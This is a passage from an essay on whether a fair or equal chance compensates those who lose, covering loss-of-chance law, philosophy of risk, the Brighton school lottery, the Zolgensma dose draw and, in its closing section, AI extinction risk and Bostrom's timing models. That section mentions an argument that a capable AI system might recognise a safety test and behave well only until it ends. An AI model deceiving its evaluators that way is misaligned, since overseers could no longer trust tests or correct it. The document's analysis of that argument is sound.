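This made Gregg an awkward claimant. After a relapse in 1998, his doctors gave him only palliative treatment, and his chance of survival was about 10 or 15 percent. By the trial in 2001, his own expert put it at 20 to 30 percent, and by the time the House of Lords heard his appeal, he had gone three more years without a relapse. Lord Phillips thought the other judges were wrong to compare 42 percent with 25, because the second figure reflected Gregg's condition years later rather than the effect of the delay. He suspected that the delay had made the cure more painful without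 preventing it. Baroness Hale questioned whether anyone could say the delay had reduced his chances, since he had been in the lucky minority at every stage. Both voted against him, while Lord Nicholls and Lord Hope would have awarded him damages for his reduced prospects while he was still alive.

The Massachusetts formula has the same problem. Suppose 100 patients have the prospects in the court's example, and late diagnosis saves no one who would have died with prompt treatment. Prompt treatment would have left 55 dead, but 85 die with late treatment, so the doctors' mistakes cause 30 deaths. At $600,000 each, the damages for those deaths are $18 million. Paying $180,000 to each of the 100 patients or their families would also total $18 million. But 15 of the patients are alive and well. If only the 85 bereaved families can claim, the doctors pay $15.3 million, which is $2.7 million less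 than they owe under the formula.

Paying $180,000 to the families alone is inconsistent with treating either the lost chance or the death as the loss. If the loss was the chance itself, the fifteen survivors should also get $180,000 each, since they lost the same thirty percentage points. If the loss was death, the survivors should get nothing and the families should get more. The delay caused thirty of the 85 deaths, so each family should get 30/85 of the full loss, or about $212,000.

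The second seems much closer to the truth. It is hard to believe that a doctor still owes a woman nearly a third of the value of her life when she is healthy ten years after her cancer. A defender of the chance could say that she did lose something but got it back when she recovered, like the owner of a stolen bicycle that the police return. That might justify a modest sum for the years of worry, but not $180,000. There are also practical reasons to reject survivors' claims. Hale pointed out that courts like to settle damages once, and that setting sensible sums for future harm would often mean waiting to see what happened. Those reasons no longer apply once the patient is cured, yet few if any cured patients demand the value of their lost chances.

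### Whether being put at risk is a harm

Philosophers have debated the same question. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argues that it is. She separates the harm of an injury from the harm of being exposed to it, and thinks people have an interest in avoiding the exposure even when no injury follows. Ordinary behaviour gives this some support. People pay for safer cars and houses away from rivers, and a family that is never flooded rarely thinks it wasted its money. If someone secretly moved the family onto a flood plain, he would seem to have taken something it had paid for.

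In *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995), Stephen Perry takes the opposite side, denying that risk is a form of damage in its own right. One of his concerns is that many probabilities describe groups. Gregg's 42 percent chance described how patients like him had fared, and the figure depends on which patients he is compared with. Before the trial, doctors found that he had a rarer form of the disease with a worse outlook. This lowered the chance he could claim to have lost, although the discovery changed nothing in his body.

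This is a strong reply to the view that a statistical chance is something a person owns. It is weaker when the risk doesn't depend on how people are grouped. If a man spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it, points it at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger, most people would accept that her risk of being shot is one in six. Even so, if the gun doesn't fire and she sleeps through it, it's difficult to say how her life has gone worse. The man wronged her terribly, and the police should arrest him, but he may not have left her worse off.

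In *Imposing Risk* (2017) and earlier articles, John Oberdiek argues that putting people at risk takes away safe options and so reduces their autonomy, even if they never come to harm. For example, if someone lays hidden traps on a path that a neighbour never uses, the neighbour isn't hurt, but he no longer has a safe path. This account also fits Gregg better than percentages do. He could have had treatment while the cancer was confined to his armpit, and he lost that option because of his doctor.

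The sleeping woman had no plans for the moment the man pulled the trigger, so it's unclear which option he took from her. An option also has to be worth having. Prompt treatment was an option for the boy who fell from the tree, but it could not have saved his hip joint if the fall had already destroyed it. Oberdiek can answer that people have to plan their lives on the evidence available to them, so a path that looks dangerous on good evidence is closed to a sensible person even if every trap is broken. That is true, but it makes the harm depend on what people know and how they act on it, and the neighbour knew nothing about the traps.

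Philosophers still debate whether a risk of harm is itself harmful. Thomas Rowe, who wrote with Hersch on lotteries, published *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be Harmful?* in 2021. That year, in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Kritika Maheshwari argued that risk isn't harmful in itself, rejecting the claims that it harms people by frustrating their preferences or limiting their autonomy. She accepts that it can have harmful effects, such as distress. Her view fits how courts treat patients who recover, who may be compensated for their anguish but not for the risk they faced.

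If Finkelstein is right that a risk is a harm, then a chance of something good is presumably a benefit for the same reason. But the kidney patient's chance ended when she lost, just as a risk ends for someone who survives it.

### The finalists who turned up

All the claimants in these cases said that somebody had wrongly deprived them of a chance. The loser of a fair draw can't claim that, because she was given her chance and it failed. If the hospital had promised both patients a place in the kidney draw and then carelessly left one out, the patient left out would be in Miss Chaplin's position, and it would make sense to ask what a one-in-two chance of a kidney was worth.

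In *Chaplin v. Hicks*, Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton said that damages should put the claimant as nearly as possible where she would have been if the other side had kept the contract. Taken literally, this might have meant letting her draw lots, with a twelve-in-fifty chance of winning £417 and otherwise nothing. The court instead gave her £100 outright, which left her better off than if Hicks had let her compete and then rejected her.

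Thirty-seven of the women who kept their appointments went home without a job. They had been given the same average chance that Chaplin missed, but they had no claim for £100 because Hicks had given them what he promised.

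## How people respond to losing a fair draw

A finalist whom Hicks interviewed and rejected had no claim for damages, but she could still have been furious. A loser's calm or anger may suggest whether the draw gave her something, but it is not certain evidence of what the chance was worth to her. Two large public lotteries and several laboratory experiments give some idea of how people react to such draws, but many of the reactions come from people who had not lost yet or who were choosing for somebody else.

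### School places in Brighton and Hove

In February 2007 the council of Brighton and Hove announced that its oversubscribed secondary schools would stop giving priority to the children who lived nearest. *The early impact of Brighton and Hove's school admission reforms* (Allen, Burgess and McKenna, 2010) explains that under the old rule, houses near popular schools were expensive because buying one guaranteed a place. From September 2008 the council divided the city into six catchment areas, two of which had two schools each. Brothers and sisters of current pupils came first, then other children from the area. If a school had too many applicants from its area, a computer drew lots.

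Parents protested against a planned school admissions lottery well before anyone had lost it. According to BBC News' *School lottery plan ruled 'fair'* (2007), hundreds of parents went to public meetings and almost 4,000 people signed a petition. The schools adjudicator, who rules on admissions disputes, rejected all 51 of the parents' objections. He thought drawing lots was a reasonable way to break a tie and expected the new system to produce "a greater degree of justice".

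In *Admission impossible?*, the journalist Peter Wilby argues that reforms such as allocating school places by draw are unpopular because the losers are furious and the winners aren't very grateful. He compares the protesters to householders who ignore an offer of £50 to insulate their homes but would rush to do it if they stood to lose £50. A family living beside a popular school had been almost certain of a place, so even good odds in a draw were worse than what it had before.

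After the first offers went out in March 2008, politicians and newspapers called the lottery a failure. The figures in Tes' *Lottery furore* (2008), an article in an education magazine, suggest that it had done rather little. Only two of the nine schools, Dorothy Stringer and Blatchington Mill, had to draw lots among children from their own areas. Together they had 608 places and 950 first-choice applicants, of whom 728 lived in the right area. The draw therefore cost

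728 − 608 = 120

children their first choice, out of 2,354 starting secondary school. The other 222 applicants missed out because of where they lived, without ever entering the draw. Across the city about 22 percent of children, or just over 500, didn't get their first choice, so the draw caused fewer than a quarter of these disappointments.

Allen and colleagues found much the same over the first two years. The largest group of losers lived close enough to Dorothy Stringer to have got in under the old rule, but they lost their places mainly because the council had put them in the area for Patcham High. The proportion of children from the Patcham area who went to Dorothy Stringer or the equally popular Varndean fell from 39 to 22 percent.

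Children on poorer estates had the opposite problem. In Tes' *Few lottery winners found among poor*, the education lecturer Keith Turvey said that a child from a poor estate had no chance at a popular school across town, because "you're not even placed in that lottery". Allen and colleagues' first analysis found no significant change in how far the schools separated rich and poor pupils, but the later version, *The short-run impact of using lotteries for school admissions*, reports that the sorting of pupils between schools increased. *Ballots in School Admissions*, a commentary on school lotteries, notes that outside the UK people have worried more about who gets into these draws than about whether the draws are fair, and Brighton's experience supports that concern.

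It's also hard to say how much the 120 children lost. At Blatchington Mill, 64 percent of pupils passed five or more GCSEs with good grades, including English and maths, compared with 36 percent at Hove Park, the other school in the same area. The gap came largely from differences in the pupils each school admitted. On a measure that adjusts for pupils' backgrounds and earlier test scores, Falmer High, which had the worst results in the city, did as well as Blatchington Mill. Still, a parent whose child went to Hove Park could easily think the draw had deprived the child of a good education.

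Few families seem to have left the state system over the draw. Brighton College, a private school, reported a 43 percent rise in interest in places for eleven-year-olds at its prep school, but Allen and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of children moving to private schools. Most parents may have accepted the result, or they may have been unable to afford the fees.

### Eighteen years of the same draw

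The council still uses the lottery. For September 2026 it sorts applicants into eight priority groups and draws lots within any group that has more children than places. The Office of the Schools Adjudicator's *Determination* (2025) addresses many objections to these rules, including some to the draw. The ruling required the council to restore sixty places that it had planned to cut from Dorothy Stringer and Blatchington Mill.

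One objector said that fair arrangements should let families know where they stand and make sensible plans. The council had told parents that it couldn't estimate any child's chances as a percentage, since they depended on where everyone else applied. A child who loses can therefore learn that her chance was as good as that of others in her group, but not how good it was. The adjudicator held that admission rules need only explain how places are allocated, not how likely a child is to get one. The objector still had a point that a lottery makes it hard to plan, but this affects winners as well as losers, since both spend the winter not knowing the result.

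The council also moved Whitehawk, one of the city's more deprived districts, into the area for Dorothy Stringer and Varndean, and moved neighbouring Kemptown out. *More pupils to go to first choice secondary school than last year* (Booker-Lewis, 2026) reports that 1,921 of 2,270 children got their first choice and only five got none of the schools they had listed. Lewis Smith, a father of three from Whitehawk, said children were finally getting real choice "rather than having none". He was referring to new priorities for poorer children and those from outside the area, which gave them a way into schools that had been closed to them. Others still regard the draw as a nuisance. *School admission rule changes voted through* (Brighton and Hove News, 2026) records that when councillors approved further changes, one opponent listed "more random allocation" and more appeals among the bad results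 he expected.

### Free doses for a hundred babies

The second lottery was much closer to the kidney case. According to Euronews (2020), most babies with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease, die before the age of two or are paralyzed for life. Zolgensma is a one-time gene therapy for the disease. Its maker, AveXis, which was owned by Novartis, had only one factory licensed to produce it. In December 2019 AveXis announced that it would give away up to 100 doses in 2020 in countries that had not yet approved the treatment.

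Under the rules in Novartis (2020), a child had to be under two and have a diagnosis confirmed by a genetic test, and a doctor had to apply for the child. Every two weeks an outside firm held a blind draw among the eligible children. Children who lost went automatically into the next draw if they were still eligible.

Losing a draw thus did not reduce a child's claim. In the next round she had the same odds as a newcomer, and Vong would treat the sailor who lost the first draw for the buoy the same way. Lazenby, who thinks past chances should count, would presumably have given the newcomer better odds.

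Equal odds in each round didn't give the children equal odds overall, however. The company set aside 50 doses for the first six months, or about four for each draw. Suppose there were always 80 children waiting, so that each had a 5 percent chance in any one draw. A child who was almost two and could enter only two draws would have had an overall chance of

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 percent,

but one young enough to enter every draw for a year would have had

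1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 74 percent.

Anyone who defends the difference by saying that younger children were likely to benefit more is conceding that AveXis favoured them. In a June 2020 letter, the company said it had considered giving priority to the youngest children, to those about to become too old, or to whoever applied first, but had decided against weighing one child's life or expected benefit against another's.

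Patient groups objected within days of the announcement. SMA Europe's *AVXS-101 (Zolgensma®) to be made available globally through a controversial programme* (2019) welcomed the free doses but said that a blind draw was replacing proper clinical assessment. The organisation complained that a drug company was in effect making medical decisions, that European patient groups had not been involved in designing the scheme, and that thousands of babies would have to compete for a "coveted prize". *Ethical Implications of the Novartis Lottery*, a post by the American Society of Human Genetics, reports that some critics called the draw Russian roulette. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because these children were already ill and the draw could only help them.

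A network of British specialists went further and declined to take part. TreatSMA's *Update on AveXis's global Managed Access Programme for Zolgensma* reports that the network objected because random allocation ignored how ill each child was and would leave families not knowing whether their child would get treatment. While the network stayed out, British children were presumably equal only in that none of them had a chance of a dose from the draw.

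The strongest objection was that the children's claims were not equal. Under the original rules, a baby who could get another effective treatment at home had the same odds as one who could get none. AveXis accepted much of this. It apologised for putting urgency ahead of consultation, and from July 2020 it required doctors to confirm that a child had no access to other treatments or was not medically eligible for them. It kept the draw for the children who still qualified, saying it had found no alternative that met both its own principles and the community's concerns.

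Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that critics had also accused the company of avoiding hard decisions. They were partly right, because if doctors could tell which baby would be beyond help in a month, a draw that ignored this would be a poor way to choose. But once doctors have used the medical facts they trust, someone still has to choose among the remaining children, and a company that chose them itself would be suspected of favouring rich countries or families who were good at publicity.

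AveXis warned that bad press might deter other companies from offering such programmes. This warning suited its own interests, but the British decision shows that babies can lose out when people reject a draw. The programme has since ended. It treated nearly 300 children from 40 countries for free, according to Novartis' *Zolgensma global Managed Access Program (gMAP)*.

### Accepting a lottery in the laboratory

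Several of these protests came before the first draw, and most came from organisations. They show what people thought of the scheme, which may differ from what a parent thinks after losing the draw. Researchers can in principle measure the two separately in experiments.

In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied a game in which two people both gain if they agree but each prefers a different agreement. For example, one agreement might pay $10 to the first player and $2 to the second, and the other the reverse. One player makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. The proposer could also offer an equal split in some games and an unbiased lottery in others. Players accepted and rejected proposals in much the same pattern in both versions. A lottery that would leave one player far richer was therefore about as acceptable as an equal split, though it mattered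 that the lottery was unbiased.

This is good evidence that people regard a fair draw as a fair proposal, but weaker evidence about how losers respond, because a player who accepts a proposal to draw lots may still win. Refusing also costs the player money in such games, so some people may accept a procedure they think is unfair.

*Testing Theories of Fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) came closer to the loser's position by letting people respond to what had already happened to them. Players punished a harmful move much less when a random device had made it than when another player had chosen it. That fits the idea that people resent mistreatment more than a bad outcome. This explanation doesn't depend on the victim having had a good or equal chance, just as people are less angry about hail damage than vandalism even where hail is likely.

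The Vendetta Game also measures resentment after the fact. Players can take each other's assets, although doing so is costly and counterproductive. Experimenters compared equally large inequalities that had come about in different ways, and found more taking after an unfair procedure than after one that gave players equal opportunities. That is what one would expect if losers mind an unfair procedure. But players who had benefited from the unfairness also took more, even though they had nothing to avenge. They may have expected retaliation and struck first, or an unfair start may have made everybody feel that the usual rules no longer applied.

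### People who share out chances for others

A larger group of experiments is about the person who decides. In the standard dictator game, one person divides some money with another, who has no say. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *Give Me a Chance!*, had dictators divide the chance of winning a prize instead. Many gave away part of their chance even when only one of the two could win. A wish to avoid an unequal result gave them no reason to do this, because one player would get everything and the other nothing whatever the odds.

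Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013) compared several versions of the game in *Dictating the Risk*. People who gave more money in the ordinary version were more likely to equalise chances in the risky ones, but people generally gave less when the recipient's payment was uncertain. Brock and his colleagues concluded that neither a concern for equal prospects nor a concern for equal results could explain the choices alone, and that a mixture of the two might fit best. In a 2016 comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec argued that the data gave only weak grounds for ruling out the view that only prospects mattered, partly because the analysis assumed that players were indifferent to risk.

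Whoever is right, the recipients in these games made no choices. A dictator who gives a stranger a 30 percent chance of a prize shows what he thinks decency requires, but if she wins nothing, his choice isn't evidence of whether having had the chance made her any better off.

Andreoni and colleagues (2020) report in *When Fair Isn't Fair* that people most commonly chose the option that gave everyone fair prospects, then switched to the one with fair results when they could choose again after the outcome was known. Machina's mother, who refused her son a second toss, would have been in the minority. The experimenters also asked people to plan for each result and offered them ways to commit to a choice in advance. They concluded that most of those who switched were consistently following a simple rule, which was to do whatever looked fair at the moment of choosing.

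If these people had thought the first chance gave the loser something lasting, they would have had a reason to stick to their original choice. Their readiness to switch suggests they gave a failed chance little weight. It doesn't show that they were right to, and the winnings they were deciding about belonged to somebody else.

### Calm losers and angry ones

Brockner and Wiesenfeld surveyed forty independent studies in 1996 and found that people are more satisfied with an unfavourable outcome if they think the procedure that led to it was fair. But fair procedures in that literature include listening to people and explaining decisions to them. A worker who loses his job may take it better if his employer explains why, even though the explanation gave him no chance of keeping it. So the loser of a draw may be calm because someone treated her properly, whatever she thinks of her odds.

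How calmly people take a loss also depends on their temperament. If two children lose the same draw, and one father accepts the result while the other appeals, that doesn't mean the first child received more than the second. And people can be calm because they wrongly believe the draw was fair, as some men in the 1969 draft lottery may have been before they learned that the capsules had been poorly mixed.

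A satisfied loser at least has her satisfaction. Saunders mentions this as a possible reason for a utilitarian to hold lotteries, since people who value fair treatment are happier if they know a draw took place. But the benefit depends on what the loser believes about the draw, and a loser who doesn't care for lotteries gets none.

Anger is no better as a guide, because someone who loses an advantage he had no right to can be as angry as someone who has been cheated. The Brighton parents who lived next to a popular school were understandably upset at losing a near-certain place, but they had owed that place largely to the price of their houses. The children Turvey described had a better complaint, because nobody had given them a chance at all. Their complaint would have been just as good if none of their parents had signed a petition.

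Saunders suspects that people are uneasy about school lotteries because they really want every child to get the same education. If so, much of the anger is about the difference between Blatchington Mill and Hove Park, which existed before the draw. The draw could only decide which children went to which school. Parents may be right to be angry about the difference between the schools, but it doesn't give them grounds to object to the lottery.

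In both the school lottery and the Zolgensma lottery, the people who protested or accepted the result were mostly not the ones who had lost. An eleven-year-old may have an opinion about her school, but a baby who missed a dose of Zolgensma neither accepted the result nor resented it. We can't infer from her parents' feelings what fourteen days in the pool were worth to her.

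## An AI catastrophe in which everyone had the same chance

Some critics compared the Zolgensma draw to Russian roulette. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same comparison about the race between companies to build AI systems more capable than people. He fears that people could lose control of such systems and that humanity might not survive. In February 2026, he said that governments were failing in their duty by letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

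Several people who have worked on AI put the risk far higher than the one-in-a-thousand risk with Frick's vaccine. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, said he thought there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. In October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the ten-year risk at one in three (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026).

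In lectures that November, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, considered what would happen if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover in that case at roughly 50 percent. A takeover might not kill everyone, so this figure can't be compared directly with Hubinger's. Christiano also gave a figure of perhaps 20 percent for the following year, but Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, makes clear that it covers enslavement and collateral damage as well as death.

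Others doubt that such numbers mean much. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and the machine learning professor Eric Xing explains how hard it would be to make a virus that could wipe out humanity. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable, but even he said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. Still, 10 percent is a convenient figure to reason with, whatever the true figure is.

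Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. None of these people defends the gamble by saying that everyone faces the same odds. But a developer could say so, much as the doctors did to the kidney patient, so we should ask how good a defence it would be.

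### Everyone lives or everyone dies

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then preparing to release the model GPT-5, but notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asks permission.

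If the driver jumped without asking and the car crashed, all four people would have had the same 99 percent chance of surviving, but their families would be very unlikely to find that relevant.

In ordinary Russian roulette, each player risks only his own life, but in Russell's version a single shot could kill everyone. Both can give people the same individual odds. If the world's 8.3 billion people share one 10 percent risk of dying together, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving. Each would have the same chance if everybody had to fire a separate revolver with a bullet in one of its ten chambers. The expected number of deaths is also the same:

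0.1 × 8.3 billion = 830 million.

With separate revolvers, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 100,000 of the expected number, but with the shared risk it would be either zero or 8.3 billion.

| | One shared risk | Separate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of surviving | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a family of four all survive | 90% | 66% |
| Chance that nobody dies | 90% | Practically zero |
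| Chance that everybody dies | 10% | Practically zero |

Someone who mainly fears losing her family has a reason to prefer the shared risk, but someone who cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to prefer separate risks, which would leave about 7.5 billion people alive. People who are told only that their chances are equal don't learn about this difference.

Someone who dies by her own revolver could have asked beforehand why it should be her and not her neighbour, and the equal odds are at least an answer to that. A catastrophe that kills everyone doesn't raise that question, because nobody loses so that somebody else can win, as one patient had to go without the kidney for the other to get it. Everyone has the same prospects before the launch and the same result after it. By Broome's standard, throwing the kidney away is perfectly fair to both patients, so killing everyone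 would be perfectly fair too.

Everyone's chances are equal, but nobody is complaining that they aren't. People object to the risk itself, and they would object more strongly to a 50 percent risk than to a 10 percent one, even though both are equally shared. If a shelter on a remote island could save a thousand people, the rest of the world might well resent it, especially if the developers had built it for themselves. But demolishing it would make everyone's chances equal again without improving anybody's, and billions of people would still object to their 10 percent risk.

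The equal-chance defence has the advantage here that a developer could offer it without knowing how large the risk was. If everyone lives or dies together, everyone's odds are equal whether the risk is 1 percent or 99 percent. For the same reason, the defence can't show that any particular level of risk is acceptable.

It also can't tell developers when to stop. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who thinks the current risk is well into double digits, warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be

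0.98³⁵ ≈ 49 percent,

and everyone would have had an equal chance each time.

### What each person stands to gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped draw attention to the dangers of AI, offers a much stronger defence of the gamble. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might develop medicine that prevents most of those deaths.

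In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. Even if success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be one third, since two thirds of 60 is 40.

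With a 10 percent risk and the longer lifespan, people could expect 1,260 years on average instead of 40. A developer could then argue, as the government could about Frick's vaccine, that on the evidence the gamble was the best option for each person. Neither argument requires everyone to have equal chances.

Bostrom's patient decides about her own operation, whereas launching superintelligence is more like operating on a whole ward at once, including people who aren't ill. The same 10 percent risk of death can be a good bet for one person and a bad one for another. An eighty-year-old with eight years left would break even if success added about eleven months to her life, while a child with seventy years left would need almost eight more years. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and that the country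 leading AI development may gain more than others.

Many people would also refuse the bet regardless of the arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström predicts that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to a thousand. Bostrom partly allows for this. He grants that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, and waiting longer generally comes out better in his models when he gives later years less weight. But the models still count only the interests of people alive today, and he leaves those of future generations for another paper.

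Developers can add that they would die with everyone else. This makes them more sincere than somebody who risks only other people's lives, but the taxi driver also shared the risk he imposed. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. By Bostrom's simple calculation, a developer with 40 years left who cared only about living longer would accept a risk of up to 97 percent. He might also hope for money and fame that the others at risk would never share.

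### When some people die and others gain

An AI catastrophe could also leave many survivors. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive disaster with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions build on each other until they cross critical thresholds. In an accumulative disaster, some people might lose their lives or livelihoods years before others do, while some are still profiting from the technology.

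If an AI system helped somebody make a virus that killed one person in ten, and the survivors went on to enjoy new medicines and greater wealth, there would be winners and losers. Equal odds would at least mean that nobody had picked out the losers. The winners could also compensate the families of the dead, which nobody could do after an extinction.

An AI catastrophe would probably not give everyone the same chance of being harmed. A virus is likely to kill more people in crowded homes and in places without hospitals. A cyberattack on the power grid would put people on ventilators in far more danger than their neighbours. A figure such as "one in ten" would then be an average. It would describe each person's chance only to someone who didn't know who was vulnerable, and a company could find out a good deal about that before it took the risk.

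The outcome may also be partly settled before anyone hears about the risk. By the time developers finish training a system, it may already have goals that would lead it to harm people given the opportunity. A 10 percent estimate of the risk would then reflect what the developers don't know, like the odds someone gives for a coin that has already landed under a cup.

One of Bostrom's models shows how quickly such an estimate can change. It starts with seven equally likely values for the probability that a system will cause a catastrophe: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. Their average is 50 percent. The developers can run a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails one time in five. A single test changes their estimate from 50 percent to about 20 percent if the system passes, or about 80 percent if it fails, even though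 the system itself stays the same.

A developer who could run such a test and doesn't has a poor answer for the victims, since he chose not to find out. The leading companies do test their models, but Häggström argues that the tests can't be trusted, because a sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If no available test could reveal a system's goals, the 10 percent might count as an objective chance, on the definition that depends on what anyone could know at the time. But it would be odd for developers to take credit for that, because the chance would be objective only because they had built a system whose goals nobody could discover.

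Häggström concludes that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a system. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct? (2026)* likewise puts the burden of proof on people who want to build artificial general intelligence, not on their opponents. If developers can't meet that burden, they can't tell a victim how good her chance of avoiding harm was. They can only tell her that other people's chances were just as uncertain.

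### Whether anyone had to run the risk

Unlike the doctors, who could not save both kidney patients, AI developers could slow down. Christiano's coin flip applies to building AI as fast as possible. He hopes people will do better than that, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Turner also said the danger depends on what people do next.

A company may answer that the risk would exist without it. Russell believes that the head of every major AI company would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. This answer has some merit. If five companies are racing and the risk is 10 percent, it might still be 9.8 percent after one of them dropped out. That company could truthfully tell a victim that she would have been in almost as much danger without it. But adding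 0.2 percentage points to the risk that all 8.3 billion people die means more than 16 million expected deaths. Each of the five companies could also give the same answer, although together they created nearly all of the danger.

Häggström thinks competition explains the companies' race but doesn't excuse it. He compares the companies to people who always look after themselves when everyone would do better by cooperating. Russell directs his complaint at governments because they could restrain all the companies at once.

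Bostrom replies that a badly designed pause could make matters worse, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. A pause would also lead to deaths if it delayed new medicine. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

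Bostrom's timing models assume that one person in forty dies each year, more than three times the present rate, which makes waiting look more harmful. Even so, in many of them the best choice is a short pause between developing the most capable systems and deploying them. If a government rejected such a pause without good reason, it could hardly tell the victims that the risk was unavoidable.

Agreement would help more than equal odds, as it did for the two friends who bet on a coin. But hardly anyone has been in a position to agree or refuse, and even people in the field have not collectively agreed to the present pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

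Häggström criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would block almost every large project, but thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority can't consent for the people it outvotes. If 60 percent of the world voted to take the risk, 3.3 billion people would face it despite having rejected it or never voted for it. They would still have a weaker complaint than if a few executives had decided, because their votes could have stopped it, while an equal chance of surviving would give them no influence over the decision.

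Equal odds could be a good answer in one part of such a disaster. If the virus were already spreading and a health ministry had enough vaccine for only half the population, it might draw lots among people at equal risk. Somebody would have to go without, and the ministry could tell those who lost what the doctors told the kidney patient. The company whose AI had helped make the virus could not give them that answer, because it had helped create the shortage.
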